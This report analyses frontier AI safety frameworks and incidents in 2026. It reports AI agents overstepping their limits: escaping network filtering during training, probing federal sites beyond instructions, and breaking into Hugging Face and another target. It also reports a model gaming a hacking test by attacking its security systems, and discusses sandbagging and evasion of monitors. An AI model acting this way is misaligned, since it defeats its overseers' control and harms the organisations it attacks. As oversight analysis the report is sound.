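On 20 September, an agent doing a search task in training got past the new controls. It was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filtering and put questions to a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's report: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet." A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. This one depended on two assumptions, that the model could not get out and that monitoring would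 detect it if it did. The first assumption was false, but the second held. The monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it three minutes later. The run still continued for about two and a half hours before staff stopped it.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) also gives 11 days. The pause was probably shorter for some models. According to OpenAI's report, the company first stopped the affected run and later decided to pause the rest. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places the later decision just after OpenAI disclosed, on Friday 25 September, that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their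 instructions on federal websites. The company said it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

During the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal to work towards. On 23 October it announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). It had also set its strongest models to attack the new barriers, and they found new paths to the internet, which OpenAI describes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

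On 18 November, OpenAI set out the whole arrangement in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model now passes through three stages, with a safety review before it moves from one to the next.

| Stage | Who uses the model, and where | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for ordinary work, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | Alignment, filters for dangerous requests, and monitoring |
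| External deployment | Customers and the public | Alignment, filters, and investigation of misuse afterwards |

OpenAI reasons that it cannot yet rely on alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm during research, so it relies mainly on containment until a model has passed further tests. It calls the move from the first stage to the second a major change in risk, because the model can then affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products. Before that move, staff test whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and how easily they can monitor it. A release-based rule would not apply to this move, because no customer has received anything.

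A central system can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers' own programs have no stop function. Most of the delay on 20 September came after a person had started to look, so a faster switch would have helped only if the staff had already decided to use it. Another new measure, which automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, is better suited to that case.

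OpenAI set all these rules itself and can relax them as quickly as it introduced them. Its Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but no outside body has to approve a move from research to staff use.

### Laws that reach a model before release

The EU's AI Act covers only some internal uses of AI. A company that uses its own hiring software in the EU must follow the Act's rules for high-risk systems even if it never sells the software, because "putting into service" includes a company's own use. According to the Act's preamble, however, the rules for general-purpose models should not apply to a model that a company uses purely internally, if the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights.

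Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and to secure the model and its infrastructure. The Next Web points out that these duties begin once a model is on the market, and the main model in the Hugging Face breach was never placed on the market. The duties would apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, only if OpenAI had placed it on the EU market by the time of the breach. The Commission has asked OpenAI about its safety incidents anyway, and OpenAI has good reason to answer because it sells other models in Europe.

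Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to carry out lighter assessments earlier, during development, at points they set in advance, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute or when more people get access. This commitment helps with models that are headed for market, but it gives the Commission a weak basis for asking about models that are not.

California's SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to address catastrophic risks from the internal use of their most advanced models. OpenAI wrote a separate policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet its obligations in both places. The framework relies on legal compute thresholds and applies mainly to models that the company has released. It covers internal models only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight. The Hugging Face breach fits that description well, but "in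 some cases" is vague about internal use, the stage at which the breach occurred. OpenAI published the framework only weeks before staff first noticed models escaping from a test.

The US federal government has no comparable law in force. The White House accord covers training, but only as a voluntary promise. In August, members of Congress were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the article on Representative Lieu's website. State officials have used their general powers. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena over the breach, and 15 states had told the company to preserve its documents. They could take these steps without first showing that the model had crossed a computing threshold or that anyone had bought it.

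## Risk lists in company safety frameworks

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without being told to. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls the ability to carry out a long operation without direction "Long-range Autonomy". Since April 2025, the company has kept this ability on a list of research subjects, which have no capability thresholds. Every developer with a frontier safety framework similarly plans tests and safeguards for the risks on its main list, and may or may not study the rest.

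Companies usually start with a threat model, an account of how an ability could lead to harm. For biological weapons, OpenAI worries that someone with only basic training could make a known pathogen with a model's help. Companies then describe how capable a model must be to pose a serious danger, choose tests that would reveal that level of ability, and decide which protections the model would need. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives such a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. Such a model needs tighter security, and safeguards against misuse before release.

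### OpenAI's five criteria

In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI sets thresholds only for "Tracked Categories", which must meet all five criteria in the table. Three categories met them: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI published no scores for the risks that didn't meet the criteria, so the last two columns are inferences from its explanations.

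| Criterion | Requirement | Autonomous replication | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal pathway from the capability to severe harm | Probably passes | Doubtful |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Fails | Doubtful |
| Severe | A plausible threat model that ends in severe harm | Passes | Fails |
| Net new | An outcome that nobody could achieve with the tools of 2021, at that scale or cost | Passes | Probably passes |
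| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or cannot undo | Probably passes | Probably fails |

OpenAI defines autonomous replication as a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm. It therefore meets the severity criterion by definition. It is also new, since the computer worms of 2021 could spread but could not earn money to rent servers. The damage might be hard to undo once copies were running in many countries. But OpenAI said that the threat models were "not yet sufficiently mature" and that such subjects needed more work before anyone could measure them rigorously, so measurability is the criterion that keeps autonomous replication off the main list.

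Parts of a model's ability to copy itself were already measurable. A week after OpenAI issued version 2, Britain's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which has 20 groups of tasks a model would have to manage to copy itself, such as renting a server or passing an identity check. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the groups when given ten attempts at each task. These tests don't show how much harm the copies could do, so OpenAI could still argue that the scores don't track severe harm closely enough. But its automated tests for the tracked risks are also proxies. OpenAI took its criteria partly from Meta's framework of February 2025, which has counterparts for four of the five but doesn't require a risk to be measurable.

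Persuasion was a different problem for OpenAI, which said that persuasion risks did not fit a framework built around its definition of severe harm. The company had been testing persuasion since 2024, partly by comparing its models' arguments with replies that people had written on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. It reported that its o1 model argued better than roughly 80–90% of the human writers. In May 2025, Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported that GPT-4, when given basic facts about its opponent, was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. But winning an argument is far less harmful than killing thousands of people, and the harm from persuasion is usually gradual. Other people can also answer a false argument. A manipulated election might be an exception, because its result can be very hard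 to reverse.

Requiring all five criteria makes the filter strict. If a dangerous capability had an 80% chance of meeting each criterion, and the chances were independent, it would meet all five only about a third of the time. The criteria are not independent, since "plausible" and "severe" overlap heavily, so the real filter is probably somewhat looser. Still, a capability that fails one criterion is excluded even if it easily meets the other four.

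### Demotions in April 2025

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, "model autonomy", and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Version 2 divided model autonomy into three parts. AI self-improvement stayed on the main list, while long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became "Research Categories", areas that don't meet the criteria for the main list but could still contribute to severe harm. Nuclear and radiological weapons also became a Research Category, and persuasion appeared on neither list. Version 2 added two Research Categories for subjects that had not previously had their own categories. These were sandbagging, in which a model's performance on a test differs significantly from its performance in real use, and undermining safeguards, for example by hiding flaws in the code meant to restrain the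 model.

For Research Categories, OpenAI promised to develop threat models and tests, and to publish summaries of its findings where feasible. Its Safety Advisory Group would review the evidence "periodically", with no set deadline, and consider whether to change the framework. The company also listed a potential response for each category, such as assuming the worst plausible score when a model might be sandbagging.

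OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses long-range autonomy by requiring a report on safeguards against misalignment once a model reaches High in any tracked category. The main table of thresholds requires less. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found that a High rating in cybersecurity "probably" triggers such safeguards when staff use a model at large scale, but that High ratings in biology or self-improvement do not. A company following only the main table could therefore have a model with dangerous biological knowledge and no plan for it acting on its own.

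OpenAI moved nuclear weapons from its main risk list to a new research category for mostly practical reasons. The necessary expertise is classified, builders need fissile material and specialised equipment, and nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. A threshold written under those conditions might have been guesswork. Yet a single nuclear weapon could easily cause severe harm as OpenAI defines it, so a risk can be grave enough for the main list and still be removed because the company cannot study it properly. Within the research category, OpenAI prioritised nuclear risks over radiological ones, which it expected to be much less severe.

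Besides the severity criterion, another argument for removing persuasion is that a test before release measures how well a model argues, while much of the harm depends on who uses it, how many people they reach and whether anyone notices. OpenAI said it would ban the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate influence operations. It also supported state laws on labelling the origin of AI-generated content. A company can do all of this without a capability threshold, but it then has no stated level of model capability at which it must do more.

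OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* described the changes as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the clearer risk categories and stronger emphasis on threats such as autonomous replication and evasion of safeguards, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, had concerns. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded key areas of risk, and warned that the company's list of changes was incomplete.

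Both sides were partly right, because the Research Categories include some risks that were new to the framework and others that had been downgraded. Sandbagging and undermining safeguards were added. Autonomous replication had been part of a tracked category and lost its threshold, so those who saw more emphasis on it were looking at its new heading rather than the duties attached. Version 2 also dropped the "low" and "medium" ratings. OpenAI said these had played no operational part in its work, but under the first version, outside readers could use them to follow a model's persuasion rating from one release to the next.

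### How the demoted risks came back at OpenAI

Long-range autonomy arrived, at the latest, with the Hugging Face breach in the summer of 2026, about 15 months after OpenAI demoted it. OpenAI had defined it as a model carrying out, without human direction, a sequence of actions long enough to realise a serious threat such as a cyberattack. The breach fits that description closely, although the damage was far below the framework's definition of severe harm. Within weeks, OpenAI extended its monitoring and isolation rules for autonomous models, but its published list still treated long-range autonomy as a research subject.

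Thirteen months after removing persuasion, OpenAI brought it back under the name of manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026. It did so because the framework has to satisfy the EU's Code of Practice, which lists harmful manipulation as a risk that signatories must assess. OpenAI's examples are election interference and influence operations. It calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no levels of ability for manipulation, although it sets three each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It still argues that monitoring after release may suit the problem better than testing before it.

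The governance framework also has a much lower threshold for harm. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The *Preparedness Framework* sets a dollar threshold over a hundred times higher. The law can therefore cover risks that are too small for the *Preparedness Framework*, and someone who reads only one of the two documents will get the wrong idea of what OpenAI watches for.

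Other demoted subjects reappear in the governance framework's three levels for loss of control:

| Level | Example in the governance framework | Related Research Category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model may subtly underperform on a test when instructed | Sandbagging |
| 2 | The model can hide flaws in software that survive expert review | Undermining safeguards |
| 3 | The model can acquire resources and expand against active countermeasures | Autonomous replication |

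These levels are also exploratory, except those for self-improvement. The list names nuclear and radiological weapons, but the weapons levels describe only biological and chemical threats, and OpenAI repeats its 2025 explanation almost word for word.

When OpenAI (2026) published the governance framework, it said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach. Less than three months later, it wrote that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" that foundation. Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, and that most of the document dated back to 2023. Those thresholds are the top levels of the existing categories, so a new version written for that reason need not restore the demoted categories. OpenAI was still using version 2 on 1 September, when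 it rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, according to its *Path to Astra*. OpenAI has not yet published a successor.

In *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, OpenAI set out how it would investigate and disclose misalignment, and released six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. This partly fulfils its promise to share findings on the Research Categories, but reporting what a model did doesn't set requirements that the next model must meet before release.

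### Google DeepMind's four versions

Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, had thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. A model would reach the autonomy threshold if it could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. This was essentially what OpenAI called autonomous replication, with a threshold that someone could try to test.

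DeepMind dropped the autonomy domain from version 2.0 of its framework, on 4 February 2025, two months before OpenAI demoted its equivalent. The new version introduced an approach to "deceptive alignment", the risk that a model deliberately undermines human control, and described two levels of ability. At the lower level, a model could understand its situation and get around basic oversight, so developers would monitor its written reasoning automatically. At the higher level, the model could evade that monitoring as well, and DeepMind said it was still researching a response.

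Deceptive alignment overlaps with autonomy, but neither includes the other. For example, a model could follow a criminal's instructions to copy itself across rented servers without deceiving anyone. The 2024 threshold would have applied to that model. The 2025 levels would apply only if the model could also evade oversight, and the cybersecurity threshold only if it could give serious help with attacks.

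*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced version 3.0 of DeepMind's framework in September 2025. DeepMind added harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework, and treated misalignment as an exploratory domain. The manipulation threshold is also exploratory. It applies to a model that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm by doing so.

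DeepMind's reasoning on manipulation is close to OpenAI's, but DeepMind includes the risk in its framework. The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) notes that harm from manipulation develops relatively slowly and that society can defend itself, and uses those facts to argue against costly extra security for the model. OpenAI leaves the risk out based on much the same facts, because it requires that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. DeepMind's choice seems better, since slow harm is a reason for a lighter response and gives staff more time to use test results.

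### What a tracked level adds

Version 3.1 of Google's framework, from 17 April 2026, introduced "Tracked Capability Levels" below the existing "Critical Capability Levels". A critical level marks a heightened risk of severe harm, and a tracked level marks a risk of harm that is significant but not severe. For example, if a model could help someone carry out a chemical attack that injured a few dozen people, and that fell short of severe harm, the critical level would not require any action. The tracked level covering chemical weapons would require staff to assess the remaining risk and reduce it to an acceptable level before public release. Google does not specify how many casualties separate significant harm from severe harm, so its staff have a good deal of discretion.

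A model at a tracked level gets many of the same tests as one near a critical level, but it does not need a safety case. Google also sets no alert threshold to warn that a tracked level is near and recommends no particular grade of security for it. These lighter duties make it easier to add an uncertain risk to the list. So far Google has defined only two tracked levels, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for "stealth and situational awareness". Cyberattacks and manipulation have only critical levels.

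The stealth level came from merging misalignment and machine-learning research into one domain. Its wording is nearly the same as that of the lower deceptive-alignment level from 2025. It applies when a model understands enough about its surroundings, and can evade enough oversight, that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Uncertainty therefore counts towards the threshold, which avoids the problem with OpenAI's measurability criterion. The merged domain's critical levels concern how much AI speeds up or automates AI research.

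For a model that reaches the stealth level, Google periodically assesses the risk of misalignment, including from "high-risk" internal uses such as building security infrastructure. Google can accept the risk if its safeguards are good enough, or if the model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. These tendencies are hard to judge when a model can tell it is being tested. Google requires this decision only for external release and high-risk internal use, not for further development, so it might come too late to prevent a breach during testing. The 2025 level for models that evade monitoring of their reasoning has no direct successor.

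Misalignment went from an exploratory domain to a lower grade of threshold, but with a defined process that staff have to follow, which is probably a gain in practice. Google promises to review its framework at least yearly and has revised it every seven to nine months, which also makes a poor choice easier to correct.

### Meta's shorter list

Meta took a narrower approach. Its first framework dates to 3 February 2025, according to *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies. The framework listed six catastrophic outcomes, all in cybersecurity or in chemical and biological weapons. One was a fully automated break-in at a well-protected company. The list did not include a model escaping control. Working from specific outcomes makes testing easier to plan, but it gives staff little reason to test for outcomes that aren't listed.

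By July 2026 Meta had a second version of its framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which adds loss of control to the list of risks. Meta said the update broadened the risks it evaluates and introduced safety reports for its models. In its 9 July report on Muse Spark 1.1, Meta (2026) could not rule out that, before safeguards, the model was "high risk" for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. It rated the model "moderate or lower" for loss of control and released it with protections.

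Muse Spark 1.1 was also the model in the break-in that Meta disclosed on 5 August. Two days later, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the incident raised "fundamental questions" about Meta's containment, its detection of unusual behaviour and how it authorises weaker safeguards during tests. The incident shows that a model can do harm on its own while scoring low in the loss-of-control category, which is meant for that danger, because hacking ability counts under cybersecurity. It does not prove the loss-of-control rating wrong, since the testing company's mistake may have led the model to misidentify a real target as the practice target it was set to attack.

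### Which risks returned

All three companies have covered biological weapons and cyberattacks from the start. Their choices differ more on the risks below.

| Risk | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion or manipulation | Tracked 2023; removed 2025; exploratory, without levels, 2026 | Exploratory threshold since 2025 | Not listed |
| Self-copying | Part of a tracked category 2023; research only 2025; partly in an exploratory level 2026 | Threshold 2024; no separate threshold since 2025 | No separate category; loss of control added 2026 |
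| Evading human control | Research only 2025; exploratory levels 2026 | Approach added 2025; tracked level 2026 | Loss of control added 2026 |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked 2023; research only 2025; named without levels 2026 | Added 2025 | Not listed |

OpenAI's entries for 2026 come from the governance framework it wrote to meet legal requirements. In its own framework, OpenAI has not restored a threshold for any of the demoted risks. DeepMind has never restored a separate threshold for self-copying, although that was the most concrete of its early autonomy tests.

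Law may explain some of the pattern. OpenAI and Google both signed the EU's Code of Practice, and both now list manipulation. Meta refused to sign in July 2025 and still leaves manipulation out. Three companies are too few to establish this explanation, and DeepMind had been studying manipulation before the Code existed. But OpenAI argued in 2025 that persuasion did not belong in its framework, repeated much of that argument in 2026, and still listed the risk in the document it wrote for regulators.

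## Top safety tiers left unwritten at Anthropic and OpenAI

A risk can be on a company's main list and still have no rules at its highest level. Anthropic and OpenAI both described levels of ability at which a model would need much stronger protection than they had, but put off deciding what that protection would be. These unwritten tiers leave a smaller gap than an omitted risk does, because staff still test for the ability and have some idea when a model is getting close, but they have no instructions for what to do when it gets there. Anthropic says it rewrote its policy before any of its models got that far. OpenAI did not, and in August 2026 its staff suspected that a model called Astra had reached the top tier for hacking.

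### Anthropic's promise to define level 4

Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. It was the first framework of its kind, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each ASL is a set of safeguards that the company would have to put in place once a model passed a stated level of ability. Level 2 applied to the models of 2023. Level 3 was for models that could, for instance, substantially help someone make a biological weapon. It required better protection against misuse and theft of the model's weights, or parameters.

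Anthropic wrote out levels 2 and 3 in detail and left level 4 and above largely blank. It has since explained that it was hard to specify the right safeguards for models several generations away, and that it hoped to develop the later levels once it understood them better. The 2023 policy was firmer, committing Anthropic to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3, and so on up the scale. This is a sensible way to defer a rule because, unlike a calendar date, the deadline comes sooner if models improve faster than expected.

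Anthropic activated level 3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had passed the level 3 threshold, but it could no longer rule that out. Level 4 was still only partly defined. Two months earlier, Anthropic had described, as promised, one ability that would call for level 4: substantial help to a moderately well-funded state weapons programme. Staff concluded that Opus 4 did not need level 4 protection. Anthropic had also promised to describe the level 4 safeguards, but it had not done so and said it would add them in a later update. Williams and Freund write that the level 4 standards "were never clearly defined".

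Level 3 gives some idea of what Anthropic lost by waiting to specify level 4. To comply with level 3, the company developed increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic judges that level 3 proved feasible at reasonable cost. Engineers preparing for level 4 had no such specification to work towards. The comparison is imperfect because level 3 was also needed sooner and cheaper to meet, but it supports the view that a written tier gets people to build safeguards before they need them.

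A company can also change a written tier shortly before activating it. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated level 3, Anthropic issued version 2.2 of its policy, which narrowed the range of thieves that level 3 security was meant to stop. The new version excluded any employee who had, or could request, access to the systems that process a model's weights. State-backed groups that specifically targeted Anthropic were already excluded.

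There is a reasonable case for the change, since it is very hard to secure a system against the engineers who run it, and a standard the company could not meet would have been little use. But theft by trusted staff was hardly a speculative risk, and those staff are better placed than most outsiders to steal a model. Nine months later, Anthropic returned to the subject with a weaker, non-binding goal: to keep central records of its critical AI development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI.

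### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February 2026 and gave three reasons for restructuring it. First, its pre-set capability levels had proved much more ambiguous than it expected, as its inconclusive biology tests showed, and this weakened its case that other companies and governments should act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation, with the federal government more interested in competitiveness and growth. Third, the higher levels would require safeguards that would be very hard for one company to provide.

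The last of these bears most directly on the unwritten tier. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, on protecting model weights. RAND's highest grade, Security Level 5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable state hackers. RAND said reaching this level was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

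When Anthropic wrote the original policy, it foresaw that it would be unable to implement some later safeguards. It hoped that by the time its models reached those levels, the world would clearly see the dangers and governments would help coordinate a response. Its decision to leave the upper levels blank therefore relied on other people's behaviour as well as on better knowledge. The White House accord, signed seven months after the rewrite, makes the political part of Anthropic's explanation slightly out of date, but it doesn't oblige any rival to match expensive safeguards.

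Anthropic considered defining levels 4 and 5 in ways that made compliance easy, but decided that this would undermine the intended spirit of the policy. Instead it divided the policy in two. One part lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and the other sets out what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to manage the risks adequately.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
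|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied commitment to pause if safeguards could not keep risk acceptable | No such commitment |
| How far ahead the policy goes | Names safeguards for two levels beyond current abilities | Specifies safeguards for the next level only |
| Theft of weights by hostile states | Part of the level 4 security standard | Recommendation to the industry |
| Future safeguards | Start high, and may drop if rivals do less | Start lower, and rise if rivals do more or Anthropic has a clear lead |
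| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Listed | Removed |
| Cyber operations | Under "active assessment", without a formal category | Removed |

Anthropic's own commitments, as Williams and Freund list them, are modest. The company commits to keeping at least the level 3 protections for models that pass its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. If a model could carry out "high-stakes sabotage", in which one with access to sensitive systems manipulates how Anthropic trains or deploys later models, the company commits to describing the model's abilities and its own monitoring. If a model can automate research, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals on its roadmap.

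Two new kinds of document accompany these commitments. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals. One goal is to develop a largely automated way of attacking Anthropic's own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic says it will grade its progress in public but does not treat the goals as hard commitments. It will also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with an overall judgement of how dangerous its models are and what protects against those dangers. The reports cover models that Anthropic uses only internally if it thinks they pose significantly more risk than its public ones.

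### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund, speaking for themselves and not for GovAI, began with a rather negative view of the rewrite and became more positive as they studied it. They worried most about the loss of the pause commitment. Under that commitment, Anthropic would have faced public scrutiny, and possibly regulators, if it had released a model without adequate safeguards. An actual pause would also have been a credible sign that the danger was serious. They don't expect a Risk Report to have the same effect, even one in which Anthropic concludes that the risk is unacceptable and releases the model anyway.

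Williams and Freund were less alarmed than other critics, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. The commitment to pause had also included an exception from the start. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so whenever another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the pause was binding. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

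In their view, Anthropic could keep the commitment and actually pause, keep it and rely on the exception, or drop it openly and explain why. They prefer the last option. Relying on the exception would have given the company a reason to argue that each model added little to the existing risk, even when it added a lot. The old policy also discouraged candour because declaring that a model had passed a threshold would have had serious consequences for the company.

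Anthropic's main argument, as Williams and Freund report it, is that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. If five developers contribute equally to a danger, one that stops alone removes at most a fifth of it and takes on all the disadvantages of stopping. Anthropic adds that a company that falls behind loses its ability to do safety research and lets less responsible developers take the lead. Williams and Freund think the problem is real, but every developer that considers itself more responsible than its rivals can use the same argument, and if they all do, nobody stops. Williams and Freund therefore say that Anthropic should press harder for regulation. They also fear that other companies will copy Anthropic's weaker commitments but not its new reports.

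Williams and Freund also object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports. The policy requires an independent reviewer only if a model is "highly capable" (a very high bar) and Anthropic thinks it has significantly redacted the report. Anthropic argues that no well-established organisations exist to do more. Williams and Freund reply that a promise to work with such organisations would encourage people to found them.

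Anthropic's removal of cyber operations from its policy looks worse now than it did in February. Anthropic gave no explanation, and Williams and Freund guess that it may have decided such operations were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It may still have been right about that, since the break-ins by its own models that it reported later in the year were not catastrophes. But hacking was the first ability to put a model in OpenAI's top tier, and version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had no category for it.

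### OpenAI's instruction to halt

OpenAI had not written safeguards for its top risk tier, but it gave its staff a default rule to follow until it did. Its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds in each tracked category. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent". For the Critical thresholds in biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement, the framework gives nearly identical instructions to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

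Requiring a halt is stricter than leaving the tier blank, but parts of the rule are unclear. OpenAI did not define "development", so the halt might apply to one model, to its successors or to every model of similar ability. It also did not say whether suspecting that a model is Critical is enough to trigger the halt. On a literal reading, the halt ends once OpenAI has specified the safeguards in writing, but a separate passage requires the safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently during development, so OpenAI also has to build them. Under the framework's first version, from December 2023, OpenAI could develop a model further only if the remaining risk, after safeguards, was no worse than "high".

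As soon as the 2025 version came out, AI Lab Watch wrote that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical abilities. It also criticized the standard for High, the tier below, which requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. AI Lab Watch pointed out that this would be the right standard for any level of danger, so readers learn very little from it. It called the Critical threshold for cybersecurity "extremely high", but a model reached it within 16 months.

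OpenAI had left the tier blank, but it wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached a Critical level. This was only an expectation, whereas Anthropic had made a promise in 2023, but both had the advantage of tying the deadline to progress. OpenAI also had some warning, because in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, six months before it had one that might be Critical.

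Like Anthropic, OpenAI kept an exception for cases where a rival was less careful. OpenAI could lower its own requirements if another developer released a model with High or Critical abilities and no comparable safeguards. It would have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, find that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI did not use this exception to justify releasing Astra.

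### How OpenAI judged Astra

Under the framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical.

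OpenAI spent the next three and a half weeks on further tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write attacks on known flaws. OpenAI worried that some of the answers might have been in the training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far less text. During the test it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

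Human experts then tried Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It wrote an attack that took control of a computer when somebody opened a web file in the browser. In the operating system, it combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could gain complete control. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Its published examples fall somewhat short of "many" critical systems, so the company seems to have chosen the more cautious rating. That counts against the theory that companies will avoid declaring that a threshold has been reached when doing so would harm them, though OpenAI had more control over the consequences than Anthropic expected to have.

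| Date in 2026 | Announcement or event | What stood still | What went on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical | Work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | Work on Astra that did |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week training pause and says its framework will change | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and many other jobs involving Astra | Smaller training runs and tests under stricter controls |
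| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run it had paused | Some small experimental runs | The large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms the Critical rating and describes the safeguards it requires | Some small experimental runs | Preparation for release |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | Wider access to its most advanced hacking abilities | General use |

### What OpenAI stopped

Some work on Astra continued throughout OpenAI's pause, which began on 7 August and covered internal activities that fell short of its new security requirements. These included isolation, network controls and stronger encryption of the weights. Eleven days later, OpenAI wrote that a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting, while some training and evaluation of the model met the requirements and continued. It moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first, so the partial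 pause gave priority to research that a full pause would have interrupted.

It is harder to tell how much of this the halt clause caused. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face shortly before, and on 18 August the company cited both that incident and the preliminary findings on Astra as reasons for slowing down. On 1 September, it said it had taken the two-week pause after the Hugging Face incident to harden its training systems. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) also names two events that pushed the company to act. The 7 August pause is most closely connected with the Critical tier, because OpenAI announced it with the finding and applied it only to Astra. The company might have stopped much less without the break-in.

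The halt clause also depends on ability alone, which in this case was a poor guide to behavior. The clause applied to Astra but not to the less capable Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High and which had helped break into another company. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test in which a model given a very hard hacking task could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

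### Where OpenAI specified the safeguards

OpenAI published its requirements for Critical models in its 1 September announcement rather than in the framework, and divided them by source of harm. For misuse, safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from getting Astra to write attacks on unknown flaws in critical systems, or to carry out a full attack on a hardened target. For unauthorised actions by the model itself, OpenAI requires a very high standard of alignment, and safeguards that can quickly detect and contain actions that might cause significant harm. This second set of requirements applies during development as well as after release.

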